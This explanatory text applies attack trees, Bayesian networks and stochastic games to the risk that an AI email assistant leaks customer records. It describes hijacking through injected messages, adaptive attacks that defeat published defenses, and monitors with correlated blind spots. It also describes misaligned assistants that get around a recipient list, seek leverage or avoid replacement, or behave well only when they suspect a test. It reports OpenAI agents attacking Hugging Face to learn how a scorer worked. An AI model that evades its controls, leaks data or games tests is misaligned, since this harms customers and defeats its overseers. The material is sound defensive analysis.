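The best measurement for agents comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026). It tested four AI judges, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, and 174 fixed rules that look for suspicious patterns in text. The test used 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. The judges and rules received only the action, and the test assumed that the agent was already compromised, so the results are relevant to both hijacked and misaligned agents.

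| Pair of defenses | Misses of each alone | Joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one judge let a dangerous action through, the other did too about half the time, which corresponds to a β of about 0.46 in the beta-factor model. The rules and the judge, however, missed dangerous actions almost independently.

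Yang also calculates how many independent layers a pair is worth, by dividing the logarithm of the pair's joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the two layers' miss rates. For the two judges, this gives ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers. The probability rule, which multiplies miss rates, counts them as two layers, and the minimum rule used for the medical assistant counts them as one. For similar AI judges, the correct count is between these two and closer to one.

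These results change which defense a company should add. If it already has one judge, adding the second reduces misses from 10.5 to 5.2 percent. Adding the fixed rules instead reduces them to 1.3 percent, even though the rules are less accurate than the second judge when tested alone. Making one layer more accurate may also leave overall misses unchanged. An extra set of rules for cloud services lowered the rule layer's own miss rate by about a fifth, but the judges would have stopped every additional action it caught.

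*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this reasoning to choosing which safety research to pursue. It argues that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique over a more reliable one that fails in the same cases as existing techniques.

The test had some limits. The rule layer's developers had used two of the three collections of actions to improve the rules, which missed 52.9 percent of the third. Nobody tried to write actions that would get past both layers. Some actions may also be hard for any judge to recognize as dangerous. Yang estimates that this difficulty explains 32 to 62 percent of the connection between the judges' misses, depending on how it is measured. If difficulty is the cause, a judge from another company is likely to miss the same actions.

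Evidence from other tasks also suggests that using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a review of AI in software security, reports that programs written by different models for the same problem also tended to fail the same tests. A vote among five of them gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed.

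Majority voting can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model alone. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 gave the correct answer, but the majority often gave the same wrong one. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models that answer questions about images were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

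These question-answering tests show that an analyst shouldn't set β to zero just because two models have different names, but they don't provide a value of β for injection filters.

### A hundred copies of one model

A company that runs many assistants usually runs copies of one model. Suppose it runs 100 copies, and each has a 0.005 probability of trying to leak records in a given quarter. If the copies act independently, the probability of at least one attempt that quarter is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 percent.

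Now suppose there is a one in ten chance that training gave the model a harmful trait. Each copy has a 0.05 probability of making an attempt if the model has the trait, and zero probability otherwise. The average probability for each copy is still 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but the probability of at least one attempt among 100 copies falls to 0.1 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), or about 10 percent.

The drawback of this apparent improvement is that if the model does have the trait, about five copies will make an attempt in the same quarter. The last row of the table shows a compromise in which the company runs 20 copies of each of five models, and each model has its own one in ten chance of having the trait.

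| Arrangement | Average number of attempts | At least one attempt | Five or more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent copies | 0.5 | 39% | 0.016% |
| 100 copies of one model | 0.5 | 10% | 5.6% |
| 20 copies of each of five models | 0.5 | 28% | 0.6% |

Five or more attempts are about 350 times as likely with a shared trait as with independent copies. If the company used a tree with "at least one leak" at its root, it would therefore choose the arrangement with the greatest risk of disaster. If it could cope with one leak but not five, the root should be "five or more leaks" or the total damage.

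Using several models reduces the risk of a mass failure but makes small failures more frequent. The table probably overstates the benefit, because it assumes that the five models acquire the trait independently. Developers use similar data and training methods, so if one model has a harmful trait, the others are more likely to have it too.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found this combination of shared and separate errors in a harmless task, in which copies of small models estimated unknown quantities. On any given question, the copies' random deviations were practically uncorrelated, so averaging many answers removed them, but not the error that all the copies made. Some teams of copies also shared errors because they had received the same version of the instructions. A company's assistants usually have the same standing instructions too,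 which gives them another shared cause of error.

Hijacking can also affect many copies at once, since an outsider can send the same planted message to all 100 assistants. The company can find that message after the first incident and block it for the others. But it can't filter out a trait that is part of the model, so it may have to withdraw every copy. The calculation also assumes that copies with the trait act separately, which is optimistic because OpenAI's agents encouraged one another in July 2026.

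### Joining a Bayesian network to the tree

A common-cause leaf is enough for one shared weakness. When several leaves affect one another, the analyst can add a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which events affect the probability of others. *A Probabilistic Framework for Security Scenarios with Dependent Actions* (Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer, 2014) keeps the two diagrams separate, using the tree to determine which combinations of steps succeed and the network to determine how likely each combination is.

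In their example, an attacker tries to infect a computer with a virus by email or on a USB stick. The virus has to run, and antivirus software blocks it if the software is installed and running. The attacker can get around this with a fake antivirus program that disables the real one. The method has four steps:

1. Draw the tree and write down its structure function, which gives 1 for every combination of leaves that infects the computer.
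2. Draw an arrow from one leaf to another if the first changes the probability of the second. One arrow goes from "install antivirus" to "run antivirus".
3. Give each leaf a probability for every combination of the leaves that point to it. The antivirus runs with probability 0.9 if it is installed and 0 if it isn't.
4. Take each combination for which the structure function is 1, multiply its probabilities from the network, and add up the results.

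In one successful combination, the attacker sends the email but uses neither a USB stick nor a fake antivirus program. The virus runs, and the real antivirus is installed but switched off. This combination has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.0021. The probabilities of all the successful combinations add up to about 29 percent. If the analyst instead gives each leaf its overall average probability and applies the ordinary gate rules, the result is about 30 percent, which is close because the dependencies in this example happen to nearly cancel out.

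Dependencies between steps matter much more if the company uses a second copy of its email assistant to review outgoing messages. Suppose the model may have a trait that makes it careless about its operator's limits. The trait isn't a leaf of the tree, so the analyst has to add it to the network, which slightly extends the published method.

| | With the trait | Without the trait | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
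| Probability of this case | 0.1 | 0.9 | |
| The assistant obeys a planted message | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| The assistant tries to leak records unprompted | 0.05 | 0 | 0.005 |
| The reviewer misses a leak | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

A planted message still arrives with probability 0.5, and a channel is open with probability 0.8. The analyst can calculate each case separately and then combine them:

1. With the trait, the probability of a leak before review is (0.11 + 0.05 − 0.0055) × 0.8 = 0.1236. The reviewer misses 55 percent of leaks, which leaves 0.068.
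2. Without the trait, the probability before review is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. The reviewer misses 5 percent, which leaves 0.0004.
3. The weighted total is 0.1 × 0.068 + 0.9 × 0.0004 = 0.0072, or about 0.72 percent.

The ordinary calculation multiplies the averages, 2.0 percent × 0.1, and gives a risk of 0.20 percent. This understates the risk by a factor of more than three because the reviewer performs worst when the assistant is most dangerous. A simple rule-based check that missed 30 percent of leaks, whatever the model's traits, would leave a risk of 0.59 percent. That is slightly lower than the risk with the AI reviewer, even though the reviewer misses only 10 percent of leaks on average.

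Without a reviewer, the trait barely changes the total, which is 1.96 percent with the network and 1.99 percent with the ordinary rules. Hijacking and misalignment are alternatives under an OR gate, so a connection between them only makes it a little more likely that both happen in the same quarter. Dependence is most dangerous between an attack step and the defense against it, or between two defenses.

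### The price in extra numbers

The network requires more estimates than the tree. The virus example needs 12 probabilities instead of the six it would need if its leaves were independent, and the email assistant with its reviewer needs nine instead of five. A leaf with k arrows pointing to it needs 2ᵏ probabilities, so a leaf with ten arrows would need 1,024.

Analysts can reduce this number to about one probability per cause by assuming that each cause acts separately. *Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (Aguessy, Bettan and colleagues, 2016) does this for attacks that spread through a company's network. Operators still have to set many of the inputs, such as the probability that an attack starts from the internet (e.g. 0.7) or from an internal database server (0.1). The model also assumes that software flaws are independent when it calculates the probability that an attacker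 can exploit at least one of them. A Bayesian network makes some independence assumptions unnecessary, but in practice it usually keeps others.

Estimating the probabilities is a bigger problem than computing time. Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer cut the computing time for the virus example from 3.4 seconds to 0.03 by working on small parts of the problem in turn, though they can't guarantee similar savings for every large tree. They chose the probabilities in their example by intuition and left the question of how to estimate them to other research. Kordy's slides *Probabilistic reasoning with graphical security models*, which present a 2016 version of the framework, still list "How to ensure that calculations reflect the reality?" among the challenges.

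For the email assistant, the hardest number to estimate is the probability that the model has the trait. The company can measure how often the reviewer misses planted test leaks, but this gives only the 10 percent average, not the two values that make it up. To find those, the company would have to test the reviewer on models known to have the trait, perhaps ones deliberately trained to misbehave.

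An analyst without such data can still calculate the extremes. If two defenses each miss 10 percent of attacks, at most 10 percent get past both, and none do if the defenses' weaknesses never overlap. If the decision is the same at both extremes, the company doesn't need the network. Otherwise, the most useful measurement is often the simplest one, which is to run both defenses on the same attacks and count how many get past both.

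### Do resistance to injection and good conduct go together?

The example with the careless model assumed that one trait makes an assistant both easier to hijack and more likely to misbehave on its own. This is plausible, since training a model to respect its operator's limits might reduce both risks. But a trait could also raise one risk while lowering the other. A model that follows every instruction it reads is easy to hijack but may have no aims of its own, and a model set on its own aim might ignore an outsider's instructions.

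The test results described earlier don't show a consistent connection between resisting hijacking and behaving well. Qwen3.8-27B did better than its predecessor on both, but Granite was easy to hijack and comparatively well behaved, while Google's newest Gemini models were hard to hijack but cheated relatively often.

To measure the connection properly, researchers would have to run both kinds of test on many models and allow for differences in ability, since a weak model could look safe on both tests just because it is incompetent. They would also need models from many developers, because models from the same family tend to make similar errors. Thirty models from three companies would provide much less evidence than 30 unrelated models.

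## What happens when the attacker is not fixed

A Bayesian network lets one leaf affect another, but its probabilities, like those in an ordinary tree, don't change as the attacker learns. In the email tree, a planted message has a 4 percent chance of success. The analyst sets that figure before choosing any defenses and keeps it for the whole quarter, even though an outsider who fails in January can send a different message in February, and a supplier can replace the assistant's model overnight.

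### More than one try

If an outsider sends 25 planted messages and each independently has a 4 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.96²⁵, or about 64 percent.

The email tree allows only one message. Suppose instead that an attack consists of a whole campaign, still with a 50% chance of occurring in any quarter. The table repeats the earlier comparison of defenses, with the misaligned leaf at 0.005.

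| Defense added | 1 message | 25 messages | 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 26% | 40% |
| Recipient list | 0.50% | 6.5% | 9.9% |
| Injection filter | 0.80% | 9.2% | 26% |
| Conduct training | 1.7% | 26% | 39% |

The filter catches three out of four messages in every column, but with 100 messages about 25 get through, and the attacker needs only one of them to work. The filter therefore removes about 60 percent of the total risk in the first column and only about 35 percent in the last. The recipient list still removes 75 percent, because it closes the email route for the whole quarter, however many messages the attacker sends.

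The 64 percent figure is correct only if the tries are independent. If the assistant reliably ignores a certain wording, sending the same text 25 times is little better than sending it once. But an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than 64 percent.

Failed messages also give the company a chance to notice the campaign. Suppose each one has a one in ten chance of exposing it, after which the company blocks all remaining messages. The chance of success over 25 messages then falls from 64 to about 29 percent. This monitoring does nothing against a single message, so the original tree would show no benefit from it.

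### Defenses that failed a second test

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defenses with adaptive attackers, who change their method in response to the defense. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but in the new tests the rate was above 90 percent for most of the defenses.

Two of them add instructions or markers that remind the model what the user asked for. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks against these two succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95 percent. A third defense trains the model to resist injections, and the success rate against it rose from 2 percent with fixed attacks to 96 percent with adaptive ones. An analyst could find either a low or a high success rate published for the same defense. In the email tree, a rate of 1 percent gives a leak probability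 of 0.80 percent a quarter, and a rate of 95 percent gives 38 percent.

Not every attacker can reach the higher rate. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attacks plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much computing power it would take. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, distinguish a realistic attacker, who knows neither the defense nor the user's task and can't watch the agent work, from an adaptive one, who knows both and can watch. They consider the adaptive attacker unlikely in practice. But a customer service assistant is more exposed than most agents because it answers mail from strangers, who can learn something from each reply.

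In a competition held by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 human participants collectively beat every defense they faced, even with limited information. On a selected set of cases, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time. The human result combines many attempts by many people, so it doesn't show how often one person sending one email would succeed.

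A sensible compromise is to give the leaf two values, one for opportunists and one for determined attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that opportunists send 95 percent of planted messages and succeed 1 percent of the time, while determined attackers send the other 5 percent and succeed 95 percent of the time. The average success rate is 5.7 percent, and determined attackers account for more than four fifths of the successes. A company that tested its defense only on common attacks would measure only a small part of the risk.

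Newer defenses resist adaptive attacks better. AttriGuard runs the agent a second time with the commands in outside content weakened, and blocks any tool call that the agent no longer makes. Fixed attacks never succeeded against it, and adaptive attacks succeeded 6.6 percent of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5. Other defenses that had done well against fixed attacks let through between 29.5 and 82 percent of adaptive ones. But AttriGuard detects actions caused by outside content. A misaligned agent with its own goal of sending out a record would probably make the same call in both runs, so AttriGuard would allow it. An analyst should therefore attach this defense only to the hijacking branch.

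In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a wide range of attacks. On AgentDojo, attackers who could query the trained agent repeatedly and revise their text succeeded between 0 and 10 percent of the time, depending on the model. The work also shows that an attack method's success rate can be a poor guide to its value for training. Of two earlier methods for generating training attacks, one succeeded against a small model 69 percent of the time and the other 33 percent. After training on attacks from the more successful method, the strongest new attack worked 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent after training on attacks from the other. He, Wang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to repetition, since such methods tend to find one trick and reword it. For the same reason, a long record of blocked attacks is weak evidence of security if most of them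 were variants of one message.

These lower rates are encouraging, but other attacks could succeed more often. Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defense in a test doesn't prove that nobody will break it.

### When the attacker plants data instead of instructions

An attacker can also switch to an attack the defense wasn't designed to stop. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, studied planted text that the agent mistakes for trustworthy data, such as the name of a message's sender. The agent continues its user's task but gets it wrong because it believes the false data. Against leading defenses, planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7 percent of cases, while planted data succeeded in up to 50 percent. Many of these defenses separate instructions from data, but this attack plants only data.

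In the email tree, such an attack might lead the assistant to mistake a stranger's address for a customer's and send the record there while answering an ordinary request. The agent isn't strictly hijacked, because it isn't following the stranger's instructions, but this leaf belongs beside the one for the planted instruction because an outsider causes both.

Suppose planted instructions would work 4 percent of the time and planted data 3 percent, so an attacker who has to choose one uses instructions. The company then installs the injection filter, which cuts the success rate of instructions to 1 percent but does not affect planted data. In the fixed tree, the probability of a leak falls from 2.0 to 0.80 percent. If the attacker switches to planted data, it falls only to 1.6 percent, barely below the 1.7 percent with conduct training.

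The recipient list works better here if the mail system enforces it, because the system checks the address against the company's own list and doesn't rely on the model's judgment. An analyst who drew the tree before Choi and colleagues published their results would probably have included no leaf for planted data and expected the full benefit of the filter.

### New versions of the agent

The agent also changes. When a supplier replaces the model, the leaves for obedience and for unprompted attempts both need new values. The rates of successful injections and of harmful actions both fell sharply between the two versions of Qwen described earlier, but the next update may not lower them further.

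Treating misalignment as a single unknown fact is also less reassuring when the model is updated. In the earlier example, a 1 percent chance that the model had a harmful aim limited the probability of an attempt over five years to 1 percent. Now suppose the supplier installs a new model every quarter, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a harmful aim and the same 50 percent chance of acting on it. The probability of at least one attempt in 20 quarters rises to about 9.5 percent.

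That calculation assumes successive models acquire their aims independently. The models probably share some traits, so the true figure should lie between 1 and 9.5 percent.

An agent with a memory can change even without an update. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes how a document that an agent reads during a routine search can alter its memory and affect an unrelated task weeks later. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests threats that build up over several sessions or threats with no distinct moment of attack. The survey includes gradually emerging misalignment in the second group. An analyst assessing a long-running assistant therefore has to extrapolate from tests of short tasks.

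### An agent that knows the defenses

The assistant works under the recipient list every day and can see which messages the mail system rejects, so it may know more about the list than any outsider. Agents sometimes study the controls on them. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked.

The earlier ranking assumed that the list lowers the probability of an open channel from 0.8 to 0.2 for both threats. Suppose instead that it works this well against hijackers but not at all against a misaligned assistant, which waits until it can use an image link or finds another way out. The tree then needs a separate channel leaf under each threat. With the higher estimate of 0.05 for an unprompted attempt, the calculation is:

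1. Hijacking: 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004.
2. Misalignment: 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04.
3. Either one: 0.004 + 0.04 − 0.00016 = 0.0438, or about 4.4 percent.

The original calculation gave 1.4 percent. Conduct training is now the best choice, with a remaining risk of 2.4 percent. The list is no better than the injection filter.

The list loses first place to training once the misaligned assistant can find an open channel more than about 40 percent of the time. At the lower estimate of 0.005, however, the list beats training even if the assistant can always get around it, because hijacking makes up most of the risk.

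The estimate for training may also be too optimistic, because an agent might learn to behave well only when it suspects a test. If training prevented half of the attempts instead of four fifths, the risk would be 3.6 percent, which is still less than 4.4 percent.

A defense can block both threats at the same point in the tree and still need two values, one for each threat. The tree shows where the defense acts, but the analyst has to consider separately how each attacker would respond to it. Researchers have proposed several ways to build these responses into the tree.

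### Attacker profiles

A leaf value depends on both the system and the attacker. For example, the time needed to pick a lock depends on the lock and on the burglar's skill. Pieters, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues point out in *TRESPASS* (2014) that analysts therefore have to revise these values whenever the threat changes, even if the system stays the same.

*Attacker profiling in quantitative security assessment based on attack trees* (Lenin, Willemson and Sari, 2014) separates the attacker's profile from the attack tree. Each step in the tree has a cost, a difficulty and a minimum time, and each profile has a budget, a skill level and the time available. The method discards any attack whose total cost exceeds the budget, or that includes a step too difficult or too slow for that attacker. The analyst can then run one tree against several profiles, or update the tree after a repair without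 changing the profiles.

They also suggest a formula that turns skill s and difficulty d into a probability of success:

p = eˢ⁻ᵈ / (1 + eˢ⁻ᵈ)

If skill equals difficulty, p is 0.5. An attacker whose skill is two points above the difficulty succeeds about 88 percent of the time, and an attacker two points below it succeeds about 12 percent of the time. The 4 percent in the email tree corresponds to an attacker about 3.2 points below the difficulty, and one extra point of skill would raise it to about 10 percent. The analyst can change s for a better attacker and d for a better defense, without having to guess their joint effect each time.

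Attacker profiles work well for outsiders. An analyst could write one for a bored student and another for a criminal gang, and estimate how often each kind of attacker appears. A profile of the misaligned assistant rules out almost no attacks, because the assistant's job already gives it the time, budget and skill it needs.

The attacker profile has no entry for willingness to attack. Lenin and colleagues instead assume that the attacker picks the most profitable attack, which requires a figure for what the attacker gains. Nobody has that figure for an assistant that wants to avoid replacement or close a case. Lenin and colleagues' attacker also chooses all the steps in advance and launches them at once, so a profile can describe different attackers but not one that learns during the attack.

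### An attacker who never gives up

*Reliable and Efficient Determination of the Likelihood of Rational Attacks* (Lenin, 2015) traces how later models gave the attacker more freedom. In the earliest models, the attacker could only choose a set of steps. In a later one, the attacker carried out the steps in a fixed order and stopped early if things went badly. In the next, the attacker could choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, but could try each step only once and had to stop when caught.

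*New Efficient Utility Upper Bounds for the Fully Adaptive Model* (Buldas and Lenin, 2013) removes both of those limits. The attacker can repeat any step until it works, and can carry on after being caught and paying a penalty. This means the step is certain to succeed eventually. If each try succeeds with probability p and costs E on average, including any expected penalty, the attacker needs 1/p tries on average, at an expected cost of E/p.

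For the email assistant, if each planted message costs the outsider €10 and works 4 percent of the time, the expected cost of a hijack is 10 / 0.04 = €250. With the injection filter, only 1 percent of messages work, so the expected cost rises to €1,000. The analyst combines these expected costs using the usual rules for minimum cost. If the total is at least as large as the prize, a rational attacker won't attack.

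Giving the attacker unlimited tries makes the calculation easier, because the order of the steps no longer matters. Finding the exact cheapest attack can still be slow when branches share steps, but a lower bound on its cost is quick to calculate. The analyst can therefore trust a finding that an attack is unprofitable, provided that the inputs are right and the tree includes every route. However, Lenin acknowledges that a company may spend too much on protection against an attacker with impossible patience and money.

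Buldas and Lenin illustrate the method with a software company whose competitor might steal its code and release the product first. Success is worth 1,101,000. The cheapest theft costs 0.2, but turning the stolen code into a product costs about 2,111,000, so the attack loses money and the company counts as safe. That conclusion holds only if the attacker wants the product, because stealing the code alone costs almost nothing. Buldas and Lenin note that partial goals like stealing the code may have their own value.

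The cheapest theft also requires an exploitable bug, which exists with probability 0.006 and costs the attacker nothing. The model divides cost by probability to account for repeated attempts, and zero divided by 0.006 is zero, so it treats the bug as certain and free. Repeating a step makes sense for an action, but trying again can't create a bug in a program that doesn't have one. The error overstates the threat, which is safer in a security calculation than understating it.

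The misaligned assistant raises the same difficulty. If an analyst entered its probability of 0.005 as a step that anyone could repeat at no cost, the model would make betrayal certain. But a loyal assistant doesn't become disloyal through repeated opportunities. The model fits rather well if the assistant wants the records. Each try costs it little or nothing, so E/p stays near zero however difficult the company makes the attempt, unless the company makes success impossible or gets the assistant to care about a penalty. This leads to the same worst-case assumption as before, but the reason is the attacker's budget rather than distrust of the assistant.

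Limiting the attacker's budget restores some realism but makes the analysis much more complex. An outsider with €100 can afford ten messages, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34 percent. An analyst who crossed out the branch because its expected cost of €250 exceeds the €100 budget would therefore make a serious mistake. Lenin also studied limited budgets with Buldas and found that the attacker's best next step can change as the money runs out. In one simple case, the analyst might have to know the attacker's reward to within less than €1 for the result to be reliable. Lenin and Buldas doubted that the extra work was worthwhile.

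### Stochastic games

In all these models, only the attacker reacts. *Quantitative Verification and Synthesis of Attack-Defence Scenarios* (Aslanyan, Nielson and Parker, 2016) lets the defender react too. It divides an attack-defense tree into phases. In each phase the defender chooses its actions, the attacker chooses in response, and chance decides which actions succeed. Both sides can base their next choice on which phases have succeeded so far. This is a stochastic game, in which the next position depends on chance as well as the players' choices. Existing software can calculate the best plan for either side.

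In their variant of the virus attack described earlier, the defender can also restore the computer's settings after the file runs. An attacker who only sends an email succeeds 0.675 percent of the time against a defender who uses both countermeasures. The attacker's best plan, using both the email and the USB stick, succeeds about 2.3 percent of the time.

An attacker who can react also spends less on average. Sending the email, distributing the USB stick and running the file cost 150 in total. But the attacker has a reason to run the file only if it has arrived and the antivirus has failed, which happens about 20 percent of the time, so the expected cost is about 110. An ordinary cost calculation would overstate this by more than a third.

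Their larger case is a burglary at a warehouse that tracks its goods with radio tags. The tree has 12 basic actions, and the game has 1,072 positions. The burglar's best plan succeeds 41 percent of the time whatever the defender does. The software can also answer combined questions, such as whether any plan costs at most 150 and succeeds at least 10 percent of the time. (One does.)

A game is clearly better than a fixed tree for modeling the outsider who attacks the email assistant. The switch from planted instructions to planted data is a small game in which the company installs a filter and the attacker then picks the better of two options. But the method still needs a success probability and a cost for every action. It also assumes that actions succeed or fail independently, and that one side's gain in probability is an equal loss for the other.

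It also assumes that each side can see how the earlier phases turned out. *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis* (2022) calls this kind of assumption unrealistic, because monitoring is expensive and many attacks go unnoticed. It proposes games in which the defender sees only part of what happens. Such games would help a company that can't tell how many planted messages its assistant has ignored.

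### A game against unknown aims

Seeing only some of an opponent's moves is a different problem from not knowing what the opponent wants. To put the misaligned assistant into a game, the analyst has to give it a goal. If that goal is to leak the records, the assistant attempts a leak whenever that serves the goal, so the probability on the leaf for an unprompted attempt effectively becomes 1. The analyst can then use the game to find out whether a monitor would catch the assistant before it finished, but not how likely an attempt is.

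Assuming the wrong goal for the attacker can also lead the company to overlook a good defense. If the assistant leaks records only to close cases, the company can halve the assistant's attempts, as in the earlier example, by letting it close cases as unresolved. A game in which one side's gain is the other's loss can't represent a remedy that suits both, so a company relying on that model would turn to stronger barriers instead.

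The analyst could instead consider several possible aims. The table compares two, using the higher estimate of 0.05 for an unprompted attempt. An assistant whose only aim is to close cases emails records and gives up if the recipient list blocks the message. An assistant that aims to use the records as leverage knows about the list and finds a way around it.

| Defense | Leak probability if the agent wants to close cases | Leak probability if it wants leverage |
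|---|---|---|
| Recipient list | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| Conduct training | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Closing cases as unresolved | 3.6% | 5.5% |

If the company wants to limit the worst outcome, it should choose conduct training, which leaves a 2.4 percent risk in both columns. If it wants the lowest average risk, it should choose the recipient list, provided it puts the chance that the aim is leverage below about one third. It can decide without a full game or an exact probability for either aim.

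The comparison covers only the aims someone thought to include. Before July 2026, for example, few analysts would have listed learning how the scorer works as a reason for an agent to break into another company.
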